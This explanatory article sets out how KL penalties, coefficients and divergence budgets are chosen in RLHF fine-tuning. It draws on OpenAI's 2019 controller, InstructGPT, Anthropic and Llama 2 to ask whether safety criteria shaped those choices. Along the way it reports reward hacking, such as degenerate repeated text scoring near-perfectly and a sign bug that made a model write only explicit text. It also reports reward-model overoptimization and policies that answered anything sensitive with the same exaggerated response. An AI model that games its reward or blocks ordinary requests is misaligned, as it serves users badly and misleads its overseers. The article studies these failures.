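# How KL coefficients and divergence budgets are chosen in language-model fine-tuning

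## What a KL penalty does and what its coefficient means

To build a chat assistant or a reasoning model, developers first train a neural network to predict text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, and developers score them and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score, or reward, can come from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as comparing the result of a calculation with the known solution. Both only approximate what the developers want, so optimizing too strongly for either can produce text that scores well but is useless.

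As a precaution, developers commonly limit how far a model may drift from the model it started as. They measure the drift by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. The limit is usually a penalty in which training subtracts β times the divergence from the reward, where β is the KL coefficient. It is hard to judge whether concern about harm influenced the choice of β without knowing what β does, and the same β can permit very different amounts of drift.

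### The objective and the reference model

RL researchers call the language model under training the policy. For each prompt x it gives a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. Beside it the developers keep a frozen earlier model, the reference model, with its own probabilities π_ref(y|x). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as reference the model that has just finished supervised fine-tuning, which is also where the policy starts. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes, on average over prompts,

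$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}),$$

that is, expected reward minus β times KL.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the KL penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring sequence, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In their story-continuation tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because the human raters judged style and the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent. These are reasons to have some penalty, but they don't determine its size, and none involves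 an amount of harm.

### Measuring the divergence

For one prompt, the divergence over whole responses is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}.$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference's. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Natural logarithms give it in nats and base-2 logarithms in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For example, a policy that drops half of the reference's responses (by probability) and keeps the rest in their old proportions has a divergence of one bit, or 0.69 nats. Because the average is over the policy's responses, the divergence increases mainly when some responses become more common. Dropping a response increases it only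 by making other responses more likely.

The KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible string, as *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains, and no practical way to compute it exactly is known for neural models. Developers therefore estimate it from samples. The policy writes a response, the policy and the reference model each assign a log-probability to every token (a word or word fragment), and the code subtracts the reference model's values from the policy's to get a log-ratio for each token. These add up to the log-ratio for the whole response, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. Divergence can be reported per token or per response, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, an average of 0.01 nats per token is 5 nats over a response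 of 500 tokens.

The plain log-ratio is right on average but very noisy, and on a finite sample it can be negative, which the true KL divergence never is. In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) tested it on two normal distributions with a true divergence of 0.005, and its standard deviation was 20 times that value. He proposed using (r − 1) − ln r instead, where r is the reference probability divided by the policy probability. This estimator has the same average, is never negative, and had a standard deviation of 1.42 times the true value in the same test. It became a standard choice in RL code. Its advantage is less certain on language models, where Amini and colleagues found that its variance can be unbounded. Their own estimator computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every step of a sampled response, and its variance is never higher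 than that of the plain log-ratio.

A β of 0.05 can mean different penalties in two codebases, because the penalty also depends on where the code puts the estimate. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares subtracting the estimate from the reward with adding it to the loss, the quantity that the training software differentiates. Of the four combinations of estimator and placement it studies, only the plain log-ratio in the reward gives, on average, the true gradient of the whole-response divergence. The same log-ratio in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so on average it doesn't move the policy. In experiments training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, that arrangement was unstable at several values of β. With Schulman's estimator, training collapsed when the estimate was in the reward and was stable when it was in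 the loss, although the gradient there is biased too. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm behind many reasoning models, uses Schulman's estimator in the loss.

### The policy that training aims at

Suppose the implementation is correct and training runs to its end. Where does the policy stop? The answer has a closed form, and a few lines of algebra give it. Write the objective for one prompt as a single sum, and write r as β ln exp(r/β):

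$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution; it only fails to sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses and define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

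The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. So the optimal policy is π\*, which is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to one.

Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, points out that a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. For any two other responses, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds between them by exp(difference in reward/β). The unit of β is therefore reward per nat, and β is the amount of reward the objective subtracts for each nat of KL divergence.

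### Two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The good one has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1 under the reference model, and the bad one has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.9.

At β = 0.5, the good response's weight becomes 0.1 × e², or about 0.74, while the bad one's stays at 0.9. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the good response a probability of about 0.45. The divergence is 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.1) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.9), or about 0.41 nats. If the model always gave the good response, the reward would be 1 and the penalty 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.15, for a net of −0.15, which is worse than the unchanged model's 0.1.

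At β = 0.1, the good response's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,200. Its probability rises above 0.999, and the divergence rises to about 2.30 nats. This is close to the maximum of ln 10 ≈ 2.303, because a response that started with a probability of one in ten can become at most ten times as likely.

If both rewards are multiplied by five and nothing else changes, the exponent at β = 0.5 becomes 5/0.5 = 10, and the probability that was 0.45 rises above 0.999. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states the general rule that scaling the reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. A published coefficient therefore can't be interpreted without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference to fix that scale. Many later systems rescale rewards batch by batch during training, which, as *Reward Bias Substitution*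 notes, makes the effective coefficient β times the current standard deviation of the reward. That standard deviation usually shrinks as the policy settles on high-scoring responses, so the penalty weakens even though β is unchanged.

Fixing the reward scale still does not determine the divergence budget. In the table, the rewards stay at 1 and 0, and only the initial probability of the good response varies.

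| Reference probability of the good response | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88, at 0.33 nats | above 0.999, at 0.69 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.45, at 0.41 nats | above 0.999, at 2.30 nats |
| 0.001 | 0.007, at 0.008 nats | 0.96, at 6.43 nats |

A coefficient of β = 0.1 allows a divergence of anywhere from 0.69 to 6.43 nats, depending on the prompt. For large β, *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) approximates the divergence as the variance of the reward under the reference model divided by 2β². GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, which sets that variance to one, so for large β the divergence is roughly 1/(2β²) regardless of the prompt's difficulty. The approximation fails at the small coefficients common in practice.

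Real training also stops short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap after two million sampled continuations, and runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different divergences under the same β. The coefficient determines the optimum, but how close a run gets to it depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and chance.

The KL penalty does not depend on which response is actually good. If the reward model had swapped the two scores, β = 0.5 would have raised the bad response's probability from 0.90 to about 0.985. The KL divergence would have been only 0.06 nats, less than with the correct scores, because the reference already favoured the bad response. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a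 faulty reward can move the policy but does not correct the reward.

### Four ways to set a limit

A fixed coefficient is the simplest arrangement. The developers choose β, and the resulting divergence also depends on the reward, the prompts and the length of training.

Instead of fixing β, developers can choose a target divergence and have a controller adjust β during training. The controller raises β when the policy's divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below, as in OpenAI's 2019 system. Rescaling the reward then changes the β that the controller reaches, but not the target.

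Early stopping limits the length of the training run. Developers train the model, with or without a KL penalty, until its divergence reaches a chosen value or a trusted score not used in training stops improving, and they keep the model from that point.

A hard cap treats the divergence as a constraint, so training maximizes the reward among policies within a fixed number of nats of the reference. For a suitable β, the penalized problem is the Lagrangian form of the capped one. In the two-response example, a cap of 0.41 nats and a coefficient of 0.5 give the same policy. But the two generally stop matching when the problem changes. If the rewards are multiplied by five, the cap still gives the higher-reward response a probability of 0.45, while the coefficient makes it nearly certain.

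Strictly, a divergence budget is a target, a cap or a stopping point set at a chosen divergence, but people also use the term more loosely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes spending a "KL budget" right after introducing a penalty with a fixed β. Under such a penalty, there is no budget until somebody looks at the divergence and decides that it is too high.

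### Drift from the start and drift from the last update

A trust region is a second kind of KL limit that appears in the same training code, often under a similar name. It restricts how far one update may move the policy from the recent policy that generated the data, and it does not involve the reference model. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the two ideas to separate lines of RL research, one that penalizes distance from a baseline policy and one that constrains successive policies.

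A trust region keeps the policy close to the one that wrote the sampled responses, because those responses are informative only about nearby policies. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) enforces it by clipping. Once a token's probability has changed by more than, for example, 20 per cent relative to the sampling policy, the algorithm removes the incentive to move it further. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that this ratio is a poor, one-sample estimate of divergence. A rare token that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100 and triggers the clip, though hardly any probability has moved, while a common token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 and can escape it, though 19 per cent of the probability has gone elsewhere. They replaced the ratio with a direct estimate of divergence. On 1,460 mathematics problems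 that the starting model could already solve, their versions reached near-perfect training scores, while methods with no trust region collapsed. One of their stable versions also collapsed when they measured its distance from a recomputed policy instead of the policy that had produced the samples. These results concern whether training works at all. *TROLL* (2025) is stricter and puts a hard KL cap on every token's distribution, also measured relative to the previous policy.

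A trust region limits the size of each update but does not bound the total drift, because small steps add up. A system can use both a trust region and a KL penalty toward a fixed reference. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026), which trains a coding model to ask clarifying questions, penalizes KL from a frozen reference and also skips the rest of an iteration's passes over the data when an update's approximate KL exceeds 0.05. Because that threshold applies to individual updates, it does not measure how far the final model is from its starting point.

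Some developers change the reference during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies reference resets, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference. In theory, i rounds at coefficient β, each run to its optimum, end at the same policy as a single round at β/i. In the two-response example, five rounds at β = 0.5 reach the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, which is 2.30 nats from the original model, although no round moves more than about 0.41 nats from its own reference. In the paper's experiments, resets did better than keeping the original reference and lowering β on the matching schedule. But each reset restarts the divergence count from the new reference, so a limit meant to bound departure from a model whose behaviour developers have checked may instead bound departure from one they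 have not.

### When a limit rests on a safety criterion

Any of these numbers might have been chosen because of a judgment about harm, or simply because it gave the best benchmark result. Here, a safety criterion means a reason for the limit that is based on a tolerated or measured level of harm or misbehaviour. Three questions help to tell whether a limit was chosen using such a criterion.

1. Did the developers derive the number from a tolerated level of harm?
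2. Could a safety measurement have changed it?
3. Did they keep it when loosening it would have raised scores?

The bottom row of the table shows how developers could derive a coefficient or a divergence budget from the rate of harm they will tolerate. Suppose the response with reference probability 0.001 is harmful, the reward model wrongly scores it at 1 and everything else at 0, and the developers will tolerate it in one answer out of a hundred. They then need a β of at least about 0.43, or a cap on the divergence of about 0.014 nats on that prompt. The cap keeps the harmful response within the tolerated rate however large the reward model's error is, but the coefficient does so only if the error is no bigger than 1. Both values rest on a stated tolerance that others can dispute, unlike a β chosen by a sweep for the best win rate.

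A less demanding standard is whether a measurement could have changed the number. This requires no formula, only a test of something like harmful replies or lost refusals that would have led the developers to tighten the limit if the result had been bad. A test run after training doesn't count, because β is already settled by then.

The question about scores matters because the tightest limit may also score best, in which case a developer with no interest in safety would choose it too. Often the tightest limit does not score best. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a sweep in which cutting β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from a trusted judge from 357 to 1122 on the Elo scale, which ranks models by pairwise comparison. The recorded divergence, after smoothing, rose from 0.061 to 0.887. A developer choosing by rating would take the smallest β available, though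 the paper says its curve does not establish a safe divergence threshold. A developer who kept β at 0.1 would need a reason other than the rating, but that reason could be output variety or stable training rather than safety.

A limit can also satisfy one question but not the others. For example, a developer might try five values of β, count the harmful replies at each, and choose the value with the fewest. The developer has then used a safety measurement to choose β, but hasn't decided how many harmful replies would be too many.

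## OpenAI's 2019 controller and its targets in nats

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a book excerpt for 24 tokens, either in a positive and happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles or Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Human raters picked the best of four outputs, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. For the two style tasks, the team chose a divergence budget and used a controller to find β. For the summarization tasks, they set β by hand.

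### Where the idea came from

The penalty and the adjustable coefficient both had precedents. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used a KL penalty to improve computer-generated melodies and drug-like molecules. For the melodies, they trained a network to predict the next note in existing music, froze a copy, and then used RL to teach the network rules of music theory. Their objective was the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the frozen copy. Multiplying that by c gives reward minus c times KL, so c plays the same role as β. No set of hand-written rules captures what makes a melody pleasing, so they used the penalty to make the network keep most of what it had learned from real music. They also wanted its melodies to stay varied.

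*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PPO, includes the adjustable coefficient β as an alternative to clipping. Schulman and colleagues made β adjustable because it is hard to find one value that works across different problems, or even throughout a single training run. After each update, the algorithm measures the divergence between the old and new policies. If the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, β doubles, and if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, β halves. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, the adaptive penalty averaged 0.68 to 0.74, depending on the target. Fixed coefficients averaged 0.62 to 0.72, and the best clipping setting averaged 0.82.

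PPO's adaptive penalty is a trust region, with targets of 0.003 to 0.03 nats per action for each update. These targets are not comparable with those of OpenAI's 2019 controller, which apply to whole responses over an entire run.

### The controller step by step

Ziegler and colleagues built the controller because divergence varied between random seeds under a fixed β, which made their models hard to compare. For example, if a model trained on 20,000 human comparisons has also drifted twice as far from GPT-2 as one trained on 5,000, its higher reward may come from the drift rather than the extra data. Holding both models at the same divergence avoids this problem.

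After each batch, the controller computes

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\rm target}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\rm target}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

The fraction is the relative error, the gap between the measured divergence and the target as a share of the target. Clipping limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2. The controller then multiplies the clipped error by a gain of 0.1 and changes β by that proportion, so β never moves by more than 2 per cent in one update. The paper calls this a "log-space proportional controller", because a given error always changes the logarithm of β by the same amount.

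The table runs the controller on five invented readings, with a target of 6 nats and a starting β of 0.15.

| Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | After clipping | Change in β | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −2% | 0.1470 |
| 5.4 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −1% | 0.1455 |
| 6.6 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +1% | 0.1470 |
| 9.0 | +0.50 | +0.20 | +2% | 0.1499 |
| 6.0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0.1499 |

With this target, every reading above 7.2 nats raises β by the same percentage, so β grows no faster at 60 nats than at 9. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates. A full style run of two million samples in batches of 1,024 had about 1,950 updates, which leaves plenty of time to settle, but the controller can't stop a sudden jump in divergence. It is meant to bring the divergence back to the target, and the policy can exceed that target for a long time.

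### The numbers and the reasons for them

The team set the target at 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 nats for sentiment. In a preliminary test, it used 8 nats with a smaller GPT-2, and a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the human raters. For summarization, it used fixed coefficients of 0.1 for CNN/Daily Mail and 0.03 for TL;DR. Ziegler and colleagues don't explain why sentiment got a larger budget than descriptiveness, or why CNN/Daily Mail got a larger coefficient than TL;DR.

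The team wanted the penalty to keep output varied, keep text coherent in the style tasks and keep the reward model valid. The third purpose comes closest to a safety criterion, because a reward model outside its valid range can reward anything. To derive a target from it, the team would have had to find the divergence at which the reward model stopped tracking the raters' judgment.

The sentiment test was well suited to checking the reward model's validity, because the reward model was trained to imitate a classifier whose own score was always available for comparison. But the main experiment measured how many labels the reward model needed. At the 8-nat target, training with 20,000 to 60,000 simulated judgments worked nearly as well as training on the classifier directly. For summarization, the team addressed the validity problem by continuing to collect human judgments on the policy's latest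 summaries and retraining the reward model 19 times during the run.

The resulting summarizers mostly copied, taking 98 per cent of their sentences directly from the article on CNN/Daily Mail and 71 per cent on TL;DR. Raters still preferred their summaries to the human-written references 84 per cent of the time on CNN/Daily Mail and 96 per cent on TL;DR. The team suspected that raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model had learned what raters chose, and neither the penalty nor the retraining could correct the raters' shortcut.

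### More divergence, more reward

Because the classifier in the preliminary test was a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues could also estimate the best reward attainable at each divergence. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them with the formula for the optimal policy. The estimated reward rose with divergence. The trained policies' reward also rose, and continued to rise at divergences too large for the sampling method to reach, but the samples became less natural as divergence increased. The reward curve gives no reason to stop at 8 nats or any other value, so a developer has to base the limit on the quality of the text.

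With no KL penalty, the policy wrote the same string for all three prompts that the paper shows, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such output 99.97 per cent positive. The team also tried replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output, but the policy then wrote more varied gibberish with about the same score. It needed the penalty for diverging from the reference model to keep writing English.

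A bug showed what the KL penalty does when the reward is wrong. A code change flipped the sign of the reward and a sign in the KL term, which together reversed the reward while still drawing the policy toward natural language. The instructions for the sentiment task told raters to treat sexually explicit or offensive continuations as strongly negative, so overnight the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocuous the prompt. Without the working penalty, it would probably have produced gibberish. The paper suggests giving every labeler a way to halt a run, like the cord that stops a Toyota production line.

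Only a much tighter divergence budget could have prevented this. If a fine-tuned model always gives one kind of response, its KL divergence from the reference model is at least ln(1/p) nats, where p is the probability that the reference model gives that kind of response. A budget of 6 nats is therefore enough for a model to always produce a kind of text that the reference model writes once in about 400 attempts, and 10 nats is enough for a kind it writes once in 22,000. The team guarded against offensive text through the raters' instructions, which shaped the reward, and the KL targets added little protection.

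### From research code to library defaults

OpenAI's released code replaces the controller's gain of 0.1 with the number of samples in the batch divided by a constant called the horizon. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduced the style experiments, lists a starting β of 0.15, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000 for both tasks, although OpenAI's paper gives a target of 10 nats for sentiment. With batches of 1,024, that horizon gives a gain of about 0.1, which matches the paper.

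These settings spread through TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with RL. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page for version 0.11.4 lists adaptive control as on by default, with a starting coefficient of 0.2, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. The default learning rate, 0.0000141, is also the one OpenAI used for its style tasks. The default batch of 128 samples is smaller than OpenAI's, so β can change by at most about 0.26 per cent per update, but the maximum rate of change per sample is the same.

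Researchers reuse default targets on tasks they were not chosen for. OpenAI's target of six nats over 24-token continuations averages 0.25 nats per token. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, used the same target for answers to technical questions of up to 128 tokens. Because a full-length answer is about five times longer, its budget is about five times tighter, at 0.05 nats per token.

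Other libraries copied the mechanism, but not always the target. RL4LMs has the same clip and gain but makes the target optional, and β stays constant without one. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* requires the user to supply a starting coefficient, a target and a horizon. OpenDILab's *kl controller* also implements the 2019 rule. According to its *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* documentation, verl offers a fixed or an adaptive coefficient, but the KL penalty in the reward is off by default.

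TRL no longer has the controller. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that a rewrite of the library removed it, and that practitioners have returned to a small fixed β or, for many reasoning models, no KL term. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page for the newer version gives a single KL coefficient of 0.05 and lists the trainer as "experimental". The trainer still logs the divergence from the reference model, but its configuration has no setting for a target, so developers who want a divergence budget have to monitor the log and enforce the budget themselves.

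### When control failed

In Hugging Face's reproduction, one sentiment run with a larger GPT-2 reached 17.5 nats, nearly three times the 6-nat target. This happened because of a numerical difference in the Adam optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes. PyTorch's version made more aggressive early updates than the TensorFlow version in OpenAI's code. At a β of 0.15, the KL penalty subtracts 2.6 units of reward at 17.5 nats and 0.9 at the target, on a scale where the rewards of the reference model's own samples have a standard deviation of 1.

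A penalty that large can reverse training. Zhu and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on conversations that people had labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, using PPO with the 2019 controller and a starting coefficient of 0.05. Midway through the run, the proxy reward began to fall. They explain that the policy had moved so far from the original model that the KL term outweighed the reward. This differs from overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

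Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher divergence. Zhu and colleagues proposed a third method, advantage-induced policy alignment (APA). It fixes the KL coefficient β and uses a squared-error loss to pull the policy toward the optimum for that coefficient, whereas under adaptive control the optimum moves whenever β changes. APA reached higher rewards than PPO with less drift on the 125-million- and 1-billion-parameter models, but PPO controlled the divergence slightly better on a 6-billion-parameter model. The evidence against the controller is at most suggestive, because the comparison with and without it used one small model and one random seed, and PPO was also unstable without it. The team compared the methods only on reward and stability. They did not use a count of harmful replies to choose between them, although harmlessness was half of the dataset's purpose.

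### A cutoff at 20

de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, came closer to choosing a limit by looking at bad behaviour. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 to combine styles, such as negative and informal, with scores from style classifiers as the reward. They used TRL's adaptive control, searched over starting coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4, and discarded any run that ended with a divergence above 20. In their experience, larger divergences went with repetitive reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward, here by repeating itself. If they kept TRL's default target of 6, these were runs that the controller had already failed to hold.

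The cutoff of 20 has some features of a safety criterion. It came from observed misbehaviour, and it could reject a run despite a high reward, which matters because reward hacking raises the reward by definition. But de Langis and colleagues describe the link between the cutoff and repetition as an impression from experience. They don't specify a tolerable rate of repetition or derive 20 from a measured curve.

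The misbehaviour was also about text quality. One of their models was meant to produce toxic, negative and informal text, and a classifier labelled 18.65 per cent of its output toxic. A cutoff meant to catch repetition would accept that model if its text was fluent, and reject a harmless model that repeated itself. The same procedure would have been much closer to a safety criterion if they had counted toxic replies from models meant to avoid them, and set the cutoff where the count became unacceptable.

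## Fixed coefficients in InstructGPT and later chat assistants

Developers of later chat assistants mostly kept OpenAI's KL penalty but replaced its controller with a fixed β. OpenAI chose β for its InstructGPT models by asking people to rate the results. Anthropic and Meta published their values with little explanation, and academic teams later chose theirs by benchmark averages or by the reward itself.

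### A coefficient of 0.05 for summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the Reddit summarization task with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and set β to 0.05 for both. They repeated two of the reasons given for the penalty in 2019, that it keeps the output varied and keeps the reward model valid.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also tested how far a policy could be optimized against a reward model before the reward model stopped being useful. The researchers trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model at a range of KL coefficients, and labelers compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, human preference fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually people liked the higher-scoring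 summaries less.

A curve like this could be used to choose β, because it shows where human preference peaks. But Stiennon and colleagues don't say that they took 0.05 from it, and their final models used a newer reward model, whose peak may have been elsewhere. Truthfulness would have affected the choice only through labelers' judgments of whether a summary agreed with the post, and labelers did not rate harm.

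### The InstructGPT sweep

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Many of the training prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Labelers wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked four to nine model answers per prompt to train the reward model. The team then fine-tuned the supervised model with PPO, using a KL penalty to keep it close to its starting point and limit overoptimization of the reward model.

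To choose the KL coefficient β, the InstructGPT team trained models at several values and had labelers rate the answers for overall quality on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings were poor at 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. The final models used 0.02.

The unit of the reward helps explain the poor result at β = 2. If two answers differ by d in reward, the reward model predicts that a labeler will prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). At β = 2, the penalty for each nat of divergence is 2 units of reward, which equals the gap between two answers when labelers are predicted to choose the better one 88 per cent of the time. Few changes raise the reward by that much per nat, so the policy stays close to the supervised model. At β = 0, the policy can produce high-scoring nonsense, as in the 2019 test without a penalty.

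In theory, lowering β never reduces the optimal policy's reward-model score, so researchers could not have used that score to identify an intermediate β as the best value.

Harmlessness and truthfulness may have influenced the ratings. For the final evaluations, labelers were told to value both above helpfulness on most tasks, whereas the comparisons used in training put helpfulness first. But Ouyang and colleagues report only an overall rating for the sweep, so a coefficient that produced more dangerous answers could still have received the highest rating if its other answers were sufficiently better.

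A separate count of harmful answers might not have helped much in choosing β. Labelers also marked specific faults, such as harmful advice, violent content and insults to protected groups, but these were too rare on customers' prompts to show significant differences between models. The team had earlier asked labelers whether each answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. To choose β by harm, the team would have needed prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

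### Why a larger β did not remove the alignment tax

Training with PPO made the models worse on several public benchmarks, a loss Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
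| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The InstructGPT team tested whether a larger β, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point, would preserve more of the model's skills. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, SQuAD and DROP scores did not fully recover even at β = 2, 100 times the default, and the reward on validation prompts dropped sharply. The reference was the original GPT-3, so the incomplete recovery can't be explained by the penalty pulling the policy toward a supervised model that had already lost some of these skills.

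This may be because the penalty covers only the policy's answers to the training prompts, which came from customers. Nearly half of the customer prompts in the reward model's dataset asked for open-ended text, and only 2.6 per cent asked a question about a supplied passage. An update can damage reading comprehension while barely changing the policy's answers to customers, and the penalty will stay small. A larger β mostly reduces what the policy learns from customers' prompts.

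The team instead mixed in text from GPT-3's original training data. It added a term to the objective that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to that text, with a weight γ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\rm pretrain}}[\ln\pi(z)].$$

The last term directly trains the model to keep predicting ordinary text, including kinds that rarely appear in customers' prompts. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a γ of 20 or more reversed the regressions on SQuAD and DROP. The team used 27.8 at every model size, with eight pretraining examples for each RL episode. Labelers' ratings hardly depended on γ.

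The InstructGPT team argued for reducing the alignment tax on safety grounds, because people have an incentive to use unaligned models if alignment makes models less capable. But it chose γ, the weight on the pretraining data, using reading comprehension and validation reward, and truthfulness got worse. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the models trained with pretraining data gave fewer true answers than those trained without it, at all three sizes and under all three prompt formats. With the standard question-and-answer prompt, the share of true answers fell from 75.5 to 71.2 per cent for the largest model. For the smallest, it fell from 54.6 to 29.7 per cent, below the 31.2 per cent scored by the original GPT-3 of that size.

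### Anthropic's and Meta's values

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used a KL coefficient of 0.001. They expected it to have a very minor effect during most of training and wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically below 0.1. On their reward scale, a difference of 0.1 between two answers means that people would choose the higher-scoring one 52.5 per cent of the time. Where they introduce the coefficient, they cite no measurement of harm or quality as the basis for choosing it.

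They checked for overoptimization by splitting their human comparisons in half, training one reward model on each half, and using one to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the checking model gave lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimization. The team also proposed collecting new human comparisons on the latest policies' answers, much as OpenAI had done for summaries in 2019.

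Harmlessness scores showed that earlier policies had been overoptimized for harmlessness and were probably still underoptimized for helpfulness. These policies had learned to give the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Because of these scores, Bai and colleagues changed the mix of training prompts rather than the KL coefficient. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

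*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) set β to 0.01 for Meta's chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and to 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. The paper says that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, but it doesn't explain why the larger models got half the coefficient. Meta also used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop training, so β was not the only limit on drift.

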